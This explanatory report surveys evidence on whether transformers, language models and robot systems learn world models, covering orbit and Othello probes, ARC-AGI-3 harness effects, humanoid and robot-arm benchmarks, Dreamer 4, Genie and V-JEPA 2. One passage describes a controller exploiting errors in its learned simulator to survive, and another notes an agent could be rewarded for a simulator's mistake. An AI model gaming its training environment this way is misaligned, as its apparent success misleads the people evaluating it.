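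Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, changed the orbit network to see whether it would find the right law. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as two random words. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, but small errors then accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They therefore added noise to the training inputs, which taught the network to correct such errors.

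The network then predicted orbits well but did not use Newton's law. With 100 past positions in its context window, it represented the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). It had learned something like Kepler's description of orbits, which preceded Newton's explanation. When Liu and colleagues cut the context to two positions, the results reversed, and a probe could read the force with an R² of about 0.999.

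Simple mechanics explains why. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r(t) is the position at time t and a is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Two positions are not enough to determine an ellipse without the law of gravity, so the network has to work out the acceleration.

This is a good demonstration that an ordinary transformer can learn Newton's law, but the researchers gave it a lot of help. They chose a context of two positions because they already knew what kind of equation Newton's law is. Every planet in their data also orbited a sun of the same mass. In the original study the sun's mass varied, so two positions would not have been enough to predict the third.

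The network with the longer context also made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction would therefore favour a Keplerian model over a Newtonian one in this world. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Newtonian network would do better in situations unlike its training data, such as a planet passing a second star, but they did not show this.

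### Partial models and local rules

The positive and negative results are easier to reconcile if a world model can be partial. Next-token training does little to teach a network distinctions that never affect the next token. Othello-GPT can confuse two boards with the same legal moves and still predict moves almost as well, and a network that always takes the shortest route can do so without representing the side streets. Richens and colleagues' theorem does not contradict this, because it applies to general agents, and a network that fails after one detour is not one.

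A network may also compute its model of the world with many local rules. A programmer would write one general procedure for flipping Othello discs on any square. A network might instead have thousands of separate rules, such as "if the last move was D3, D4 was yours and D5 is mine, then D4 is now mine". Together, these rules could give the right board in nearly every ordinary game but fail in unusual positions. Vafa and colleagues cite two studies that found such "bags of heuristics", one in Othello-GPT and one in language models doing arithmetic.

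These rules do not rule out a world model, since the network may use them to calculate the state of the board. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), three of the researchers behind Othello-GPT say they think a network can have a genuine world model that explains only part of its behaviour, with brittle heuristics explaining the rest.

### Why the results may not carry over to large language models

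All these worlds are simple and have fixed rules. The taxi and Othello tests also need a complete list of states, which nobody could write for a real setting such as a kitchen. An LLM trains on far more varied data than any of these networks, which could push it towards general models because separate rules for every situation would take up too much room. But an LLM also has far more room for separate rules, and experiments on small networks cannot show which effect is stronger.

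The positive results are just as hard to transfer to language models. Twenty million random games cover Othello thoroughly, including moves no good player would make. Most text is more like the championship games or the shortest paths, because people usually write about sensible actions. Reinforcement learning may help, but none of these experiments tested that.

The orbit study is better evidence about whether a network can discover a law from data than about whether an LLM knows one, since LLMs have read about Newton's law many times. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three 2025 models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces, and asked for the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. The models could probably have written down Newton's law if asked, so it is more likely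 that they failed to recognise that it applied than that they didn't know it.

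## Tests of large language models on physical, spatial and planning tasks

In July 2025, *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* stated that LLMs "lack an embodied understanding of the physical world". It quoted the developers of PARTNR, a test of household tasks, who had found that the best models coordinated poorly, lost track of their tasks and had trouble recovering from errors. In November 2026, Playground, a company that evaluates robot systems, ranked two general-purpose language models above every system built specifically for robot control in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*. Like Gemini, both models accept images as well as text.

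### Maps inside full-size models

Probes like those that found Othello boards in small networks have also found geographic information in large language models. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of thousands of places through Meta's Llama 2 models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activity. The predicted locations formed a recognisable map of the world. Other probes could estimate when a historical figure died or when an artwork was released.

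A model could contain such a map without using it, so interventions matter here too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A pattern for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found that the model could choose a rhyme before writing the line that ended with it, which is planning on a very small scale.

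These experiments show that full-size models contain organised knowledge about the world and use some of it. But a fact such as the location of Dallas does not depend on what an agent does, whereas a world model has to predict what changes after an action. The evidence on whether language models can do this comes mostly from their behaviour.

### Measuring motion in a video

QuantiPhy tests whether a model can work out physical quantities from a video. For example, a question might give the width of a rolling ball as 7 centimetres and ask for its speed. If the ball moves three times its own width in half a second, the answer is 42 centimetres per second. The model has to measure the motion rather than rely on knowing how fast balls usually roll.

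According to Le Fil IA's *Code-as-World* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 54.8 on the validation questions and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B scored 40.2. A much smaller model with 9 billion parameters scored 55.4 after its developers trained it with reinforcement learning on about 2,600 simulated scenes. This suggests that practice with physics can compensate for smaller size, and the training method already existed in January. These scores are from August, before GPT-6 Astra came out, so the best models may now do better. Most people would also struggle to judge speeds by eye, so a score of 55 may be better than it looks.

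### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is closer to what Hassabis meant by planning. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. A player might press a key, see a shape rotate, and have to work out what the key does and how to win. People can solve all the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, describes it as a test of exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning, and says a player's model of the game must predict future states.

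GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games) and 99.9% with a different one. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person tested. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that it also needed the non-standard harness.

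The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the other also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long conversations. At medium reasoning effort, Astra scored 38.6% with the standard harness and 98.4% with the other. OpenAI had noticed the same effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

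The higher score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, who can remember their recent thoughts without writing them down. The lower score shows how much depends on memory. Some of Astra's apparent inability to understand a new world came from forgetting what it had already understood. Hassabis had listed better memory among the possible breakthroughs, but in this case changing the software around the model was enough.

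ARC Prize also found that Astra wrote down compact descriptions of each game. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces one of these notes from the foundation's analysis. The note begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…" and records the level, the direction of a rotating hub and the lengths of its moving parts. Astra then matched each operation to the control that performed it and used these rules to plan its moves.

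This is a world model in the planning sense. Astra built it in its context window while playing, without changing its weights or using a separate video simulator. Marcus, who has campaigned for symbolic world models for years, called the result "extraordinarily vindicating". But he thought the key question was how robust the ability was, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also complained that outsiders knew little about how Astra worked, which makes it hard to say whether OpenAI achieved the result by scaling or by finding one of Hassabis's missing breakthroughs.

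The games are much simpler than a kitchen, since nothing happens until the player moves and a rule discovered on one turn still holds on the next. The test also came out in March, which gave developers time to build similar games and train on them. But in these games, Astra meets the standard set out earlier for evidence against Hassabis's claim, because it predicts the results of unfamiliar actions well enough to plan at least as efficiently as most people.

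### Planning and prediction in words

Language models' results on planning tests have changed a lot since 2024. One common test asks for the steps needed to rearrange coloured blocks. If a red block is on top of a blue one and the goal is the reverse, the shortest plan has four steps: lift the red block off, put it down, pick up the blue one and place it on the red one. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of such problems. When they replaced the names of the actions with unrelated words such as "attack" and "feast" but kept the logic the same, the model solved 52.8%. With the ordinary words, it solved about 24% of problems that needed at least 20 steps.

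The same explanation would be hard to apply to Astra's results, because nothing in an ARC-AGI-3 game has a familiar name and the player must also discover the rules. A model that could plan only with words from its training data would do badly at these games.

In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4 could simulate a text game. They gave it the complete state of the game and an action, such as turning on a tap above a cup, and asked for the next state. When something was supposed to change, GPT-4 got the new state right at most about 60% of the time. At that rate, errors would quickly compound over a longer plan.

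Astra must predict single steps much better than this to play as it does. But in ARC-AGI-3 the player sees the real result after every action, so a wrong prediction wastes only a move or two. Planning a whole sequence in advance is harder. In *Claude plays robotics*, a study published by Anthropic in July 2026, Berman, Ilie and colleagues gave models a map of an L-shaped hallway and had them write every command for a four-legged robot before it set off, without a camera. They report that models still failed at long plans of this kind. A small error in the first turn sends the robot into a wall, and the plan has no step for detecting the mistake.

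### Finding the way

The hallway was one of eleven navigation tasks in the study by Berman and colleagues. In another, the robot followed coloured markers along a winding path, then had to return to the start from memory after the markers vanished. A third put invisible walls between the robot and a goal it could see. The models chose only the speed and direction, while a separate pretrained neural network moved the legs. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100 across all eleven tasks. The models' main weaknesses included unstable spatial memory and difficulty knowing where the robot was.

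Later models seem better at some kinds of spatial reasoning. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra built a 3D model of a car's transmission in design software and used a cheap robot arm to paint a copy of a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The painting took five iterations. These are demonstrations by OpenAI and one of its employees, so they show Astra's best performance rather than its typical performance.

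Four leading models were tested in October 2026 on RoboColiseum, a set of simulated robot tasks. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, they beat specialised robot policies at following instructions and at spatial understanding, but all four did worse than a specialised policy called Paimon at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest total of the four, 76.28%, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 75.99%.

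### The humanoid test

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) shows this difference between knowing what to do and doing it particularly well. The firm gave language models a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. There were ten tasks:

- **Reasoning:** play a given melody on a toy piano, play a checkmate in one move, add a number on an abacus
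- **Moving objects:** carry a box to a shelf, put a dish in a dishwasher, put laundry in a washing machine
- **Assembly and tools:** fit a part onto a cart, pour water through a coffee dripper, water plants
- **Mobility:** walk to a goal

Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the files it wrote, such as notes and code. It then attempted ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, starting each with a copy of those files. To succeed at the coffee task, the robot had to get at least 150 millilitres through the dripper and spill no more than 5%.

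GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. With partial credit, their scores were 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7. Astra succeeded every time with the piano, the abacus and the cart, and every model reached the goal in every walking episode without knocking into the packages. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the rack in 90 episodes, and no model got any laundry into the machine.

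If all 40 episodes of the four walking tasks counted as successes, Astra's other 21 successes came from the 50 episodes of chess, shelving, dishwashing, coffee and watering, since it failed all ten laundry episodes. Its overall success rate of 61% is therefore a poor guide to how it did on either walking or laundry.

The models worked as coding agents, which look at the camera image, write a program, run it and see what the robot did. They did not choose every joint movement as it happened. Berman and colleagues estimate that keeping a legged robot upright by direct control would take about 83 commands a second. The language models they tested managed fewer than one every two seconds, even without reasoning first, so faster software has to do the balancing.

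The models probably did not write that software themselves. In July, no model in Berman and colleagues' study could make a G1 stand up from the floor, either by setting its joints directly or by writing a controller. The researchers concluded that models could not control humanoids without a pretrained policy. It seems unlikely that every model had learned to write a perfect walking program by November. The flawless walking was probably due more to a ready-made controller than to the models, which had more room for error in deciding where to put a hand and when to close it.

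Humanoid robots commonly have three layers: a language model that interprets the scene, a trained network that turns its instructions into commands, and a controller that coordinates the body. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) removed the middle layer. GPT-6 Astra instead decided what to do and in what order, called ready-made programs for walking, picking things up and opening drawers, and received feedback from the software on whether each had worked. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot gathered coffee bags, threw away spoiled cartons and fetched medicine that was out of view, which Astra located from stored images.

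### Physical robots

Tests with real robots matter more than simulations because simulated objects don't have sticky surfaces or loose screws unless a programmer adds them. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time on Ember-0, a set of 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, and that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later. The robotics company XDOF runs the test and repeats every task 30 times. In one task, the robot has to pull a towel to bring the toy on it within reach. In another, it has to tilt a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to tie a knot in a rope or spread out a T-shirt. Every model had failed the T-shirt task in 143 earlier attempts.

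Playground found the same acceleration over a wider range of tests. On the five benchmarks it had followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system could complete at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Most tasks with real robots remained unsolved.

Whole jobs are harder still. Robots' Last Exam, a test that opened to the public in late November with ten real workplaces, includes making bubble tea, making coffee and working a till. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on manipulation, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026). This is consistent with the result on Ember-0. If a drink takes ten movements and each works 41% of the time, a robot has about a one in 7,500 chance of finishing it without a mistake, though one that can correct its mistakes would do better.

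Combining language models with specialised robot policies has limited benefits. In Berman and colleagues' tests, language models that controlled a robot arm directly completed at most 5.5% of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. They did far better when they supervised a policy trained for such work, but the pair usually did worse than the policy alone because the model sometimes overruled a good movement. The strongest models did help with tasks that the policy could not do alone. Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026) reports a 48% success rate for GPT-6 Astra working with a specialised policy on part of another benchmark.

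Speed is a separate problem. *Robot-Use Agents* points out that slow thinking and internet delays leave long gaps between an LLM's commands. A robot can wait for the next command when it is deciding where to put a box, but not when it is dropping a glass.

### How jagged current models are

The humanoid results are a good example of what Hassabis called "jagged intelligence", because most adults can put clothes in a washing machine, while many could not find a checkmate.

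However, some of the unevenness may come from the robot. A person who had to steer a three-fingered hand by writing programs, with one camera and no sense of touch, might also fail to pick up a sock. Artificial Analysis' results would be easier to interpret with a human baseline under the same conditions. Without one, they show that an LLM cannot do laundry with this robot, but not whether a poor understanding of cloth is the reason.

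Small changes to a single task are better evidence, because the robot's body stays the same. Some LLMs could write a program that made Berman and colleagues' four-legged robot stand up from a collapsed position. When the starting positions also included lying on its back, Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded. In RoboColiseum, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When the researchers added an instruction to hold the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands.

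新智元 concluded from the pot test that LLMs lack physical common sense. It is at least as likely that the model had learned what handles are for but did not apply it, much like the 2025 models that failed to recognise gravity in a list of numbers. The hint gave away most of the answer, so the test can't distinguish between the two explanations, though the difference hardly matters to someone who wants to leave a robot alone in a kitchen.

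A newer model can do worse than its predecessor on some tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6 at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn, but it scored 3% on the course with invisible walls, where Opus 4.6 scored 15%. An average over many tasks hides changes like these.

Astra, however, scored near-perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, so its performance can have varied little between the test's games, even though each has different rules. 量子位 describes the gains of Astra's successor on Ember-0 as spread across the tasks. According to Playground, models made no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, then improved sharply over the next three months. Current models are still uneven across tasks, but weaknesses can disappear within months, so a list made in January is not a reliable account of what models cannot do in December.

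### Familiar tasks and blurred pictures

A model may score well because it was trained on similar problems. Balancing a pendulum is a textbook exercise that appears often in training data, so Berman and colleagues invented a pinball game in which the model had to keep a ball in the air with two flippers. Bouncing the ball gently works better than hitting it as hard as possible.

On the first attempt at the pinball and pendulum tasks, most of the newer models did no better than the older ones, though Mythos Preview was an exception on the pendulum. The newer models did better on later attempts because they learned more from their mistakes. A model with a better grasp of physics should do better from the first try, so much of the progress was probably in using feedback. That skill is still valuable and resembles what Astra does in an unfamiliar game, but it helps least when the first mistake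 can't be undone.

A model may also fail a robot task because of poor perception or memory rather than because it lacks a world model. Every model in RoboColiseum did worse when the researchers added noise to the images or partly covered the lens, and GPT-6.1 Sol's performance fell almost four times as much as Claude Opus 5.5's. A model that misjudges the distance to a cup may still correctly predict what happens when the cup falls. With a record of its earlier actions, GPT-6 Astra could put a block in a box in all four layouts tested. Without the record, it succeeded in two, and in the other two it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed movement.

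### Simulations that models write themselves

An LLM can also write a program to simulate physics instead of predicting the outcome itself. In Code-as-World, the project behind the small model that did well on QuantiPhy, an agent watches a video and writes a file that lists the objects, their masses, the friction, gravity and the forces. The physics engine MuJoCo then runs the scene. The agent compares the result with the original video, corrects the file and tries again, up to five times. Once the file is right, the agent could change the force on a glass and see where it lands.

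This seems to count as having a world model, at least for the system as a whole, because the agent can use it to compare several pushes before making one. Craik's tide predictor was also an external device. The network must also contribute knowledge, because it has to account for friction and ignore the colour of the glass.

However, people wrote the physics engine, so an LLM's use of one does not show that it could have worked out the laws itself. An LLM with a physics engine also isn't an LLM "alone" in the strictest sense. But human engineers use the same software, and nobody concludes that they don't understand physics. A model's failure to detect errors in its simulation would be a better reason to doubt its understanding.

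JuliaHub's *The Best AI Models Fail at Physics* (2026) suggests that a model's performance on physics problems depends partly on its harness, the software that directs its work. The company had one model write simulations for four physics problems, 12 times each, under two harnesses: its own product, which controls the order in which the model must check its work, and Claude Code, a general coding agent. On a scale from 0 to 1, JuliaHub's product scored 0.366 higher on average, more than twice the gap between the best and worst of four models in an earlier comparison. The size of the difference deserves some scepticism because JuliaHub sells the higher-scoring harness. Its explanation is still plausible. A program with the wrong physics can run without an error message, and a general coding agent may then treat it as correct.

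Written simulations are also only as accurate as the numbers in them. Mass and gravity are easy to supply for a rolling ball, but a crumpled shirt bends in thousands of places and rubs against itself, and a camera can't show how slippery it is. GPT-6.2 Astra's success with the T-shirt suggests that a robot can sometimes manage without such a simulation by pulling a little, checking the result and pulling again.

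## Systems built as world models and what they can do

When a language model simulates a glass in MuJoCo, it relies on laws of motion that people programmed. The systems Hassabis had in mind use recordings, mostly video, to learn how things move. Some simulate environments where an agent can practice during training, while others predict the result of each action just before the agent takes it.

### Practising in imagination

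The 2018 experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber showed a basic problem with learned simulators, which is that a controller trained in one can exploit its errors. One network compressed each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers, and another predicted the next list from the current one and the player's action. A small controller then learned to dodge fireballs entirely within this simulation. It found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, so it survived about 2,100 time steps in the simulation but only about 190 in the real game, slightly worse than random play. When the researchers made the simulation more random, the trick became unreliable, and the controller learned to survive about 1,090 steps in the real game.

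Danijar Hafner's Dreamer agents are the best-known successors. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the first one to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. This requires cutting wood, making a series of better tools and digging deep underground. But the agent practised in the real game for up to 100 million steps, and a robot can't learn that way if its mistakes break things.

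Dreamer 4 never practised in the game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, gave it 2,541 hours of recorded play, with every mouse movement and key press. It first learned to predict the recordings and to imitate the players, then improved by practising in its own predictions. One cycle of this practice works as follows:

1. A network compresses a few seconds of a real recording into a compact representation. Suppose it shows a tree in front of the player.
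2. The policy reads the representation and the current task, such as collecting wood, and chooses an action, such as holding down the mouse button.
3. The world model takes the representation and the action, and generates the representation of the next frame, perhaps with a crack in the tree.
4. Two other parts of the network estimate whether the task is complete and how much reward is still to come.
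5. The cycle repeats from the predicted frame. At the end of the imagined sequence, training makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, and less likely if they turned out worse.

To train the world model, the researchers mix the true representation of a frame, z₁, with random noise, z₀:

z̃ = (1 − τ)z₀ + τz₁

If τ is 0, the mixture is all noise, and if τ is 1, it is the true frame. The network receives this mixture along with the earlier frames and actions, and predicts the true representation. Its basic loss is ‖ẑ₁ − z₁‖², the squared distance between the prediction ẑ₁ and the truth z₁. An additional loss trains it to take bigger steps from noise to a finished frame, so it needs only four steps per frame, where a typical model of this kind needs 64 or more. This makes it fast enough to run in real time on one chip.

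In 1,000 one-hour games of Minecraft, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of games, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. An experienced human needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond. The result is still impressive for an agent that had never played the game before these tests. OpenAI's earlier agent, which had 100 times as much data, rarely got further than making sticks.

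Dreamer 4 did not do the long-term planning itself, though. In its training, a reward loses 0.3% of its value for every step of delay. At 20 steps a second, a reward 50 seconds away counts for 5% of its full value, and a diamond 20 minutes away counts for practically nothing. Hafner and colleagues defined 20 smaller tasks, and during the test a fixed sequence of prompts set the agent's next task. The agent had learned how to do tasks such as cutting down a tree, but not the order of tasks that leads to a diamond.

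A person can also play inside Dreamer 4's world model. The player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis often added large structures that nobody had built. Dreamer 4's model has a context of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed by themselves.

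Another experiment bears on the problem of the switch and the lamp, where a recording cannot show which controls the other. The researchers gave the world model all the videos but the players' actions for only 100 hours of them. On two measures of picture similarity, this closed 85% and 100% of the gap between a model trained with no actions and one trained with all of them. A little data about actions may therefore be enough to make a lot of ordinary video useful. But the test covered only 16 frames (0.8 seconds), and a key in Minecraft does much the same thing everywhere, whereas a real push that moves a wine glass may barely move a full saucepan.

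### Genie and the agents inside it

Google's Genie 3 generates many kinds of scenes from text descriptions. It bases each new frame on the earlier frames and the user's latest action. According to *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025), it produces 24 frames a second in real time. Scenes stay largely consistent for a few minutes, and the model can reproduce what a place looked like up to a minute earlier.

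Google's *Ask a Techspert* explains that no game engine runs in the background. If the user turns away from a tree and back again, the tree is still there only because the model draws it again from memory. World Labs's Marble instead builds a 3D scene that the user can export. Objects in a stored scene stay in place when the user looks away, but Parker-Holder and Fruchter argue that worlds generated frame by frame are far more dynamic.

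Genie's greater weakness for robotics is its small range of actions. Hafner and colleagues could not compare Genie with Dreamer 4 because Genie accepted only camera movements and one general "interact" button. Users can also type events, such as a change in the weather, but the agent in the scene does not cause them. A user might be able to make a wine glass fall by typing a request, but a robot needs to know whether pushing the glass five centimetres with a certain force will make it fall.

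From 29 January 2026, subscribers in the United States could try a version that Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) call an experimental prototype in *Project Genie*. It was more limited than the one Google had shown in August. Scenes lasted at most 60 seconds, the controls sometimes lagged, and users could not trigger events by typing, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google DeepMind Launches Project Genie Prototype To Create Model Worlds* (2026). In May Google announced an extension to real places from Street View. The Genie team told heise online, in *Like 2021 with LLMs*, that they were thinking mainly of robotics and disaster simulation, and less of games.

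Google DeepMind has also put its game-playing agent SIMA into Genie's worlds. In the 2025 demonstration, SIMA received a goal and sent movements to Genie, which generated the results without being given the goal. This separation matters because a simulator given the goal might simply show the agent reaching it. Dreamer 4's world model likewise receives the agent's actions but not its task.

That demonstration tested an existing agent. SIMA 2, a Gemini-based agent that Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, could also learn in such worlds. Another Gemini model sets it tasks and scores its attempts, and the next version of the agent trains on the results. This is probably the closest Google has come to what Hassabis described, a general model that improves through practice in a generated world. But SIMA 2 improves in ordinary video games by the same method, so its progress may come from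 the practice rather than anything special about Genie. Genie may also show a door opening when it should be locked, and the Gemini model may then reward the agent for walking through.

### Predicting a summary of the future

LeCun thinks predicting every pixel is a mistake. In a video of a windy street, no model can predict where each leaf will be a second later, and a model trained to do so will waste much of its capacity on the leaves. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts only a summary of the missing part of a video. That summary can include an approaching car without describing the leaves.

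Assran and colleagues at Meta, where LeCun then worked, used this method in their 2025 paper *V-JEPA 2*. They hid parts of each video and trained the network to minimise

‖P(E(x), m) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here x is the video with parts missing, m marks where those parts are, and y is the complete video. The encoder E produces the summary, and the predictor P estimates the summary of the missing parts. The loss is the total difference between the predicted numbers and the real ones.

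If the encoder gave every video the same summary, the network could make perfect predictions without learning anything. V-JEPA 2 avoids this by producing the target with Ē, a slowly changing copy of the encoder that the loss does not adjust directly. *LeJEPA*, a late 2025 paper by Balestriero and LeCun, replaces this kind of technique with a penalty that forces the summaries of different inputs to spread out. LeCun's company AMI Labs is pursuing the same general approach.

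After training on more than a million hours of internet video, V-JEPA 2 learned about actions from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then control a robot arm in laboratories that were not in its training data. The researchers gave it a photograph of the goal, such as a cup in a new place. The system predicted a summary of the scene that would follow each of many possible movements, compared these with a summary of the photograph, and concentrated its search on the movements that gave the closest matches. It then carried out the first step, observed the result and replanned. This is almost exactly what Hassabis meant when he said a robot should imagine many trajectories before it acts.

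The arm succeeded 80% of the time at picking up a cup and putting it somewhere else, and 65% of the time with a box. The system needed about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for Cosmos, an Nvidia model that predicts video. This gives some support to LeCun's argument about wasted effort, but 16 seconds is still far too slow to catch a falling glass. For the longer tasks, people also supplied photographs of the intermediate steps. As with Dreamer 4, people chose the steps and the system worked out how to reach each one.

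### Whether generated video obeys physics

Hassabis had suggested that a video generator shows an understanding of physics if its scenes satisfy the human eye. Motamed and colleagues tested this idea in a January 2025 paper, *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* They filmed 66 situations, such as a ball rolling into a row of dominoes, and had video generators continue each scene for five seconds. They then compared where, when and how much things moved in the generated and real videos. Because real events vary slightly when repeated, they filmed each situation twice and defined a score of 100% as the similarity between the two recordings.

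The best generator scored 29.5%. OpenAI's Sora scored only 10%, although its videos were the hardest to tell from real ones. So realistic video was poor evidence of correct physics, at least for the models of that time. Newer models do better. In early 2026 researchers used V-JEPA 2, which does not generate images, to choose between a generator's possible continuations according to how predictable they were, and reached about 63%.

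Another Google DeepMind paper is closer to Hassabis's view. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, from September 2025, Wiedemer and colleagues gave Veo 3 an image and a written instruction and had it generate a video of the solution. Veo 3 could do many things it had not been specifically trained to do, such as finding the edges of objects or showing how to open a jar. It moved a marker to the exit of small mazes without crossing a wall in 78% of cases, compared with 14% for Veo 2.

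However, Veo had ten attempts at each maze, and one success was enough. A model that solves any given maze on one attempt in seven would also reach about 78%. Needing several attempts is less of a problem if another program can check the videos and pick the right one, which is easy for a maze. A robot that generates ten videos of ways to move a glass has no such program to identify which one obeys the laws of physics.

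### The robot in the car factory

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, its best model for controlling robots. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid called Apollo 2 moved metal brackets from bins into containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time. Google did not publish the number of attempts or the speed, as 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out. It is also unclear whether the 96% is per part. If it is, and mistakes are independent, a ten-part container would be completely right about two thirds of the time.

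The company also tested the model on more than 200 other tasks. Its success rate was 100% at picking up pastries with tongs, up from 5% for an earlier model, and 93% at closing a toolbox lid, up from 0%, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Its success rate at folding trousers was only 40%, up from 0%.

None of this appears to have depended on a separate world model while the robot was working. Gemini Robotics 2.5 is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. A second model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the job. The July version divided the work the same way. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) says the reasoning model plans tasks of several minutes and corrects failed steps, but mentions no simulator that compares possible futures. Both networks may well contain some internal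 model of how objects behave, as Richens and colleagues' theorem would suggest for a capable enough agent.

Simulation did play a part in training. 凤凰网 reports that Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon built digital copies of real scenes and generated thousands of practice runs in them. It also watched videos of failed attempts, suggested reasons for the failures and tested improvements. In a similar example from *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026), Argon wrote a MuJoCo simulation of a pedal bin so that a four-legged robot could practise stepping on the pedal. This example, at least, did not require training a world model on video first.

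Google has used a learned world model to test robots. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes using Veo to generate what a robot's cameras would see as it moved. The researchers compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on real robots and found that Veo could predict which versions of the control software would do better. This is useful even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate, because a developer choosing between two versions doesn't need the exact success rate of either.

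### Whether Google has merged its models

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that Google would eventually bring language, images and video together in one model. Google took a step toward this in May 2026 with Gemini Omni. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* says the model accepts any combination of text, images, audio and video and generates video, with other kinds of output to follow. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, said it "reasons about what should happen next" and has an intuitive understanding of physics (quoted in Pulse 2.0's *Google Unveils Gemini Omni, An AI Model That Can Create Videos*). This is Google's description of its own product, and the announcement was mainly about making and editing videos.

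Google kept its other main models alongside Omni. *9 demos of Gemini Omni and Gemini 3.5 in action* (Thompson, 2026) recommends Omni for creating things and Gemini 3.5 for complex tasks with many steps. When Parada (2026) announced *Gemini Robotics 2.5* in November, Google DeepMind's website still listed Gemini, Gemini Omni, Veo and Genie separately. So Google had combined Gemini's knowledge with video generation in Omni, but it still had separate models for planning (Gemini) and simulation (Genie).

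Some systems do connect language models to world models. Rao's list of uses for Gemini 4 Argon includes steering video world models in a closed loop, where Argon chooses an action, receives what the world model generates and then chooses again. SIMA 2 also connects Gemini to Genie. Both arrangements keep the language model and the world model separate, whereas Hassabis foresaw a single model, though it isn't obvious that a single model would work better.

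### The same system with and without a world model

Hassabis's claim would have much more support if adding a world model clearly improved a general AI system. There is good evidence that it improves specialised agents. In a car-racing game, Ha and Schmidhuber's controller averaged 632 points when it received only the compressed current frame, and 906 when it also had access to the network that predicted the next one. A slightly larger controller reached 788 without the predictor, so part of the difference came from the first controller's small size.

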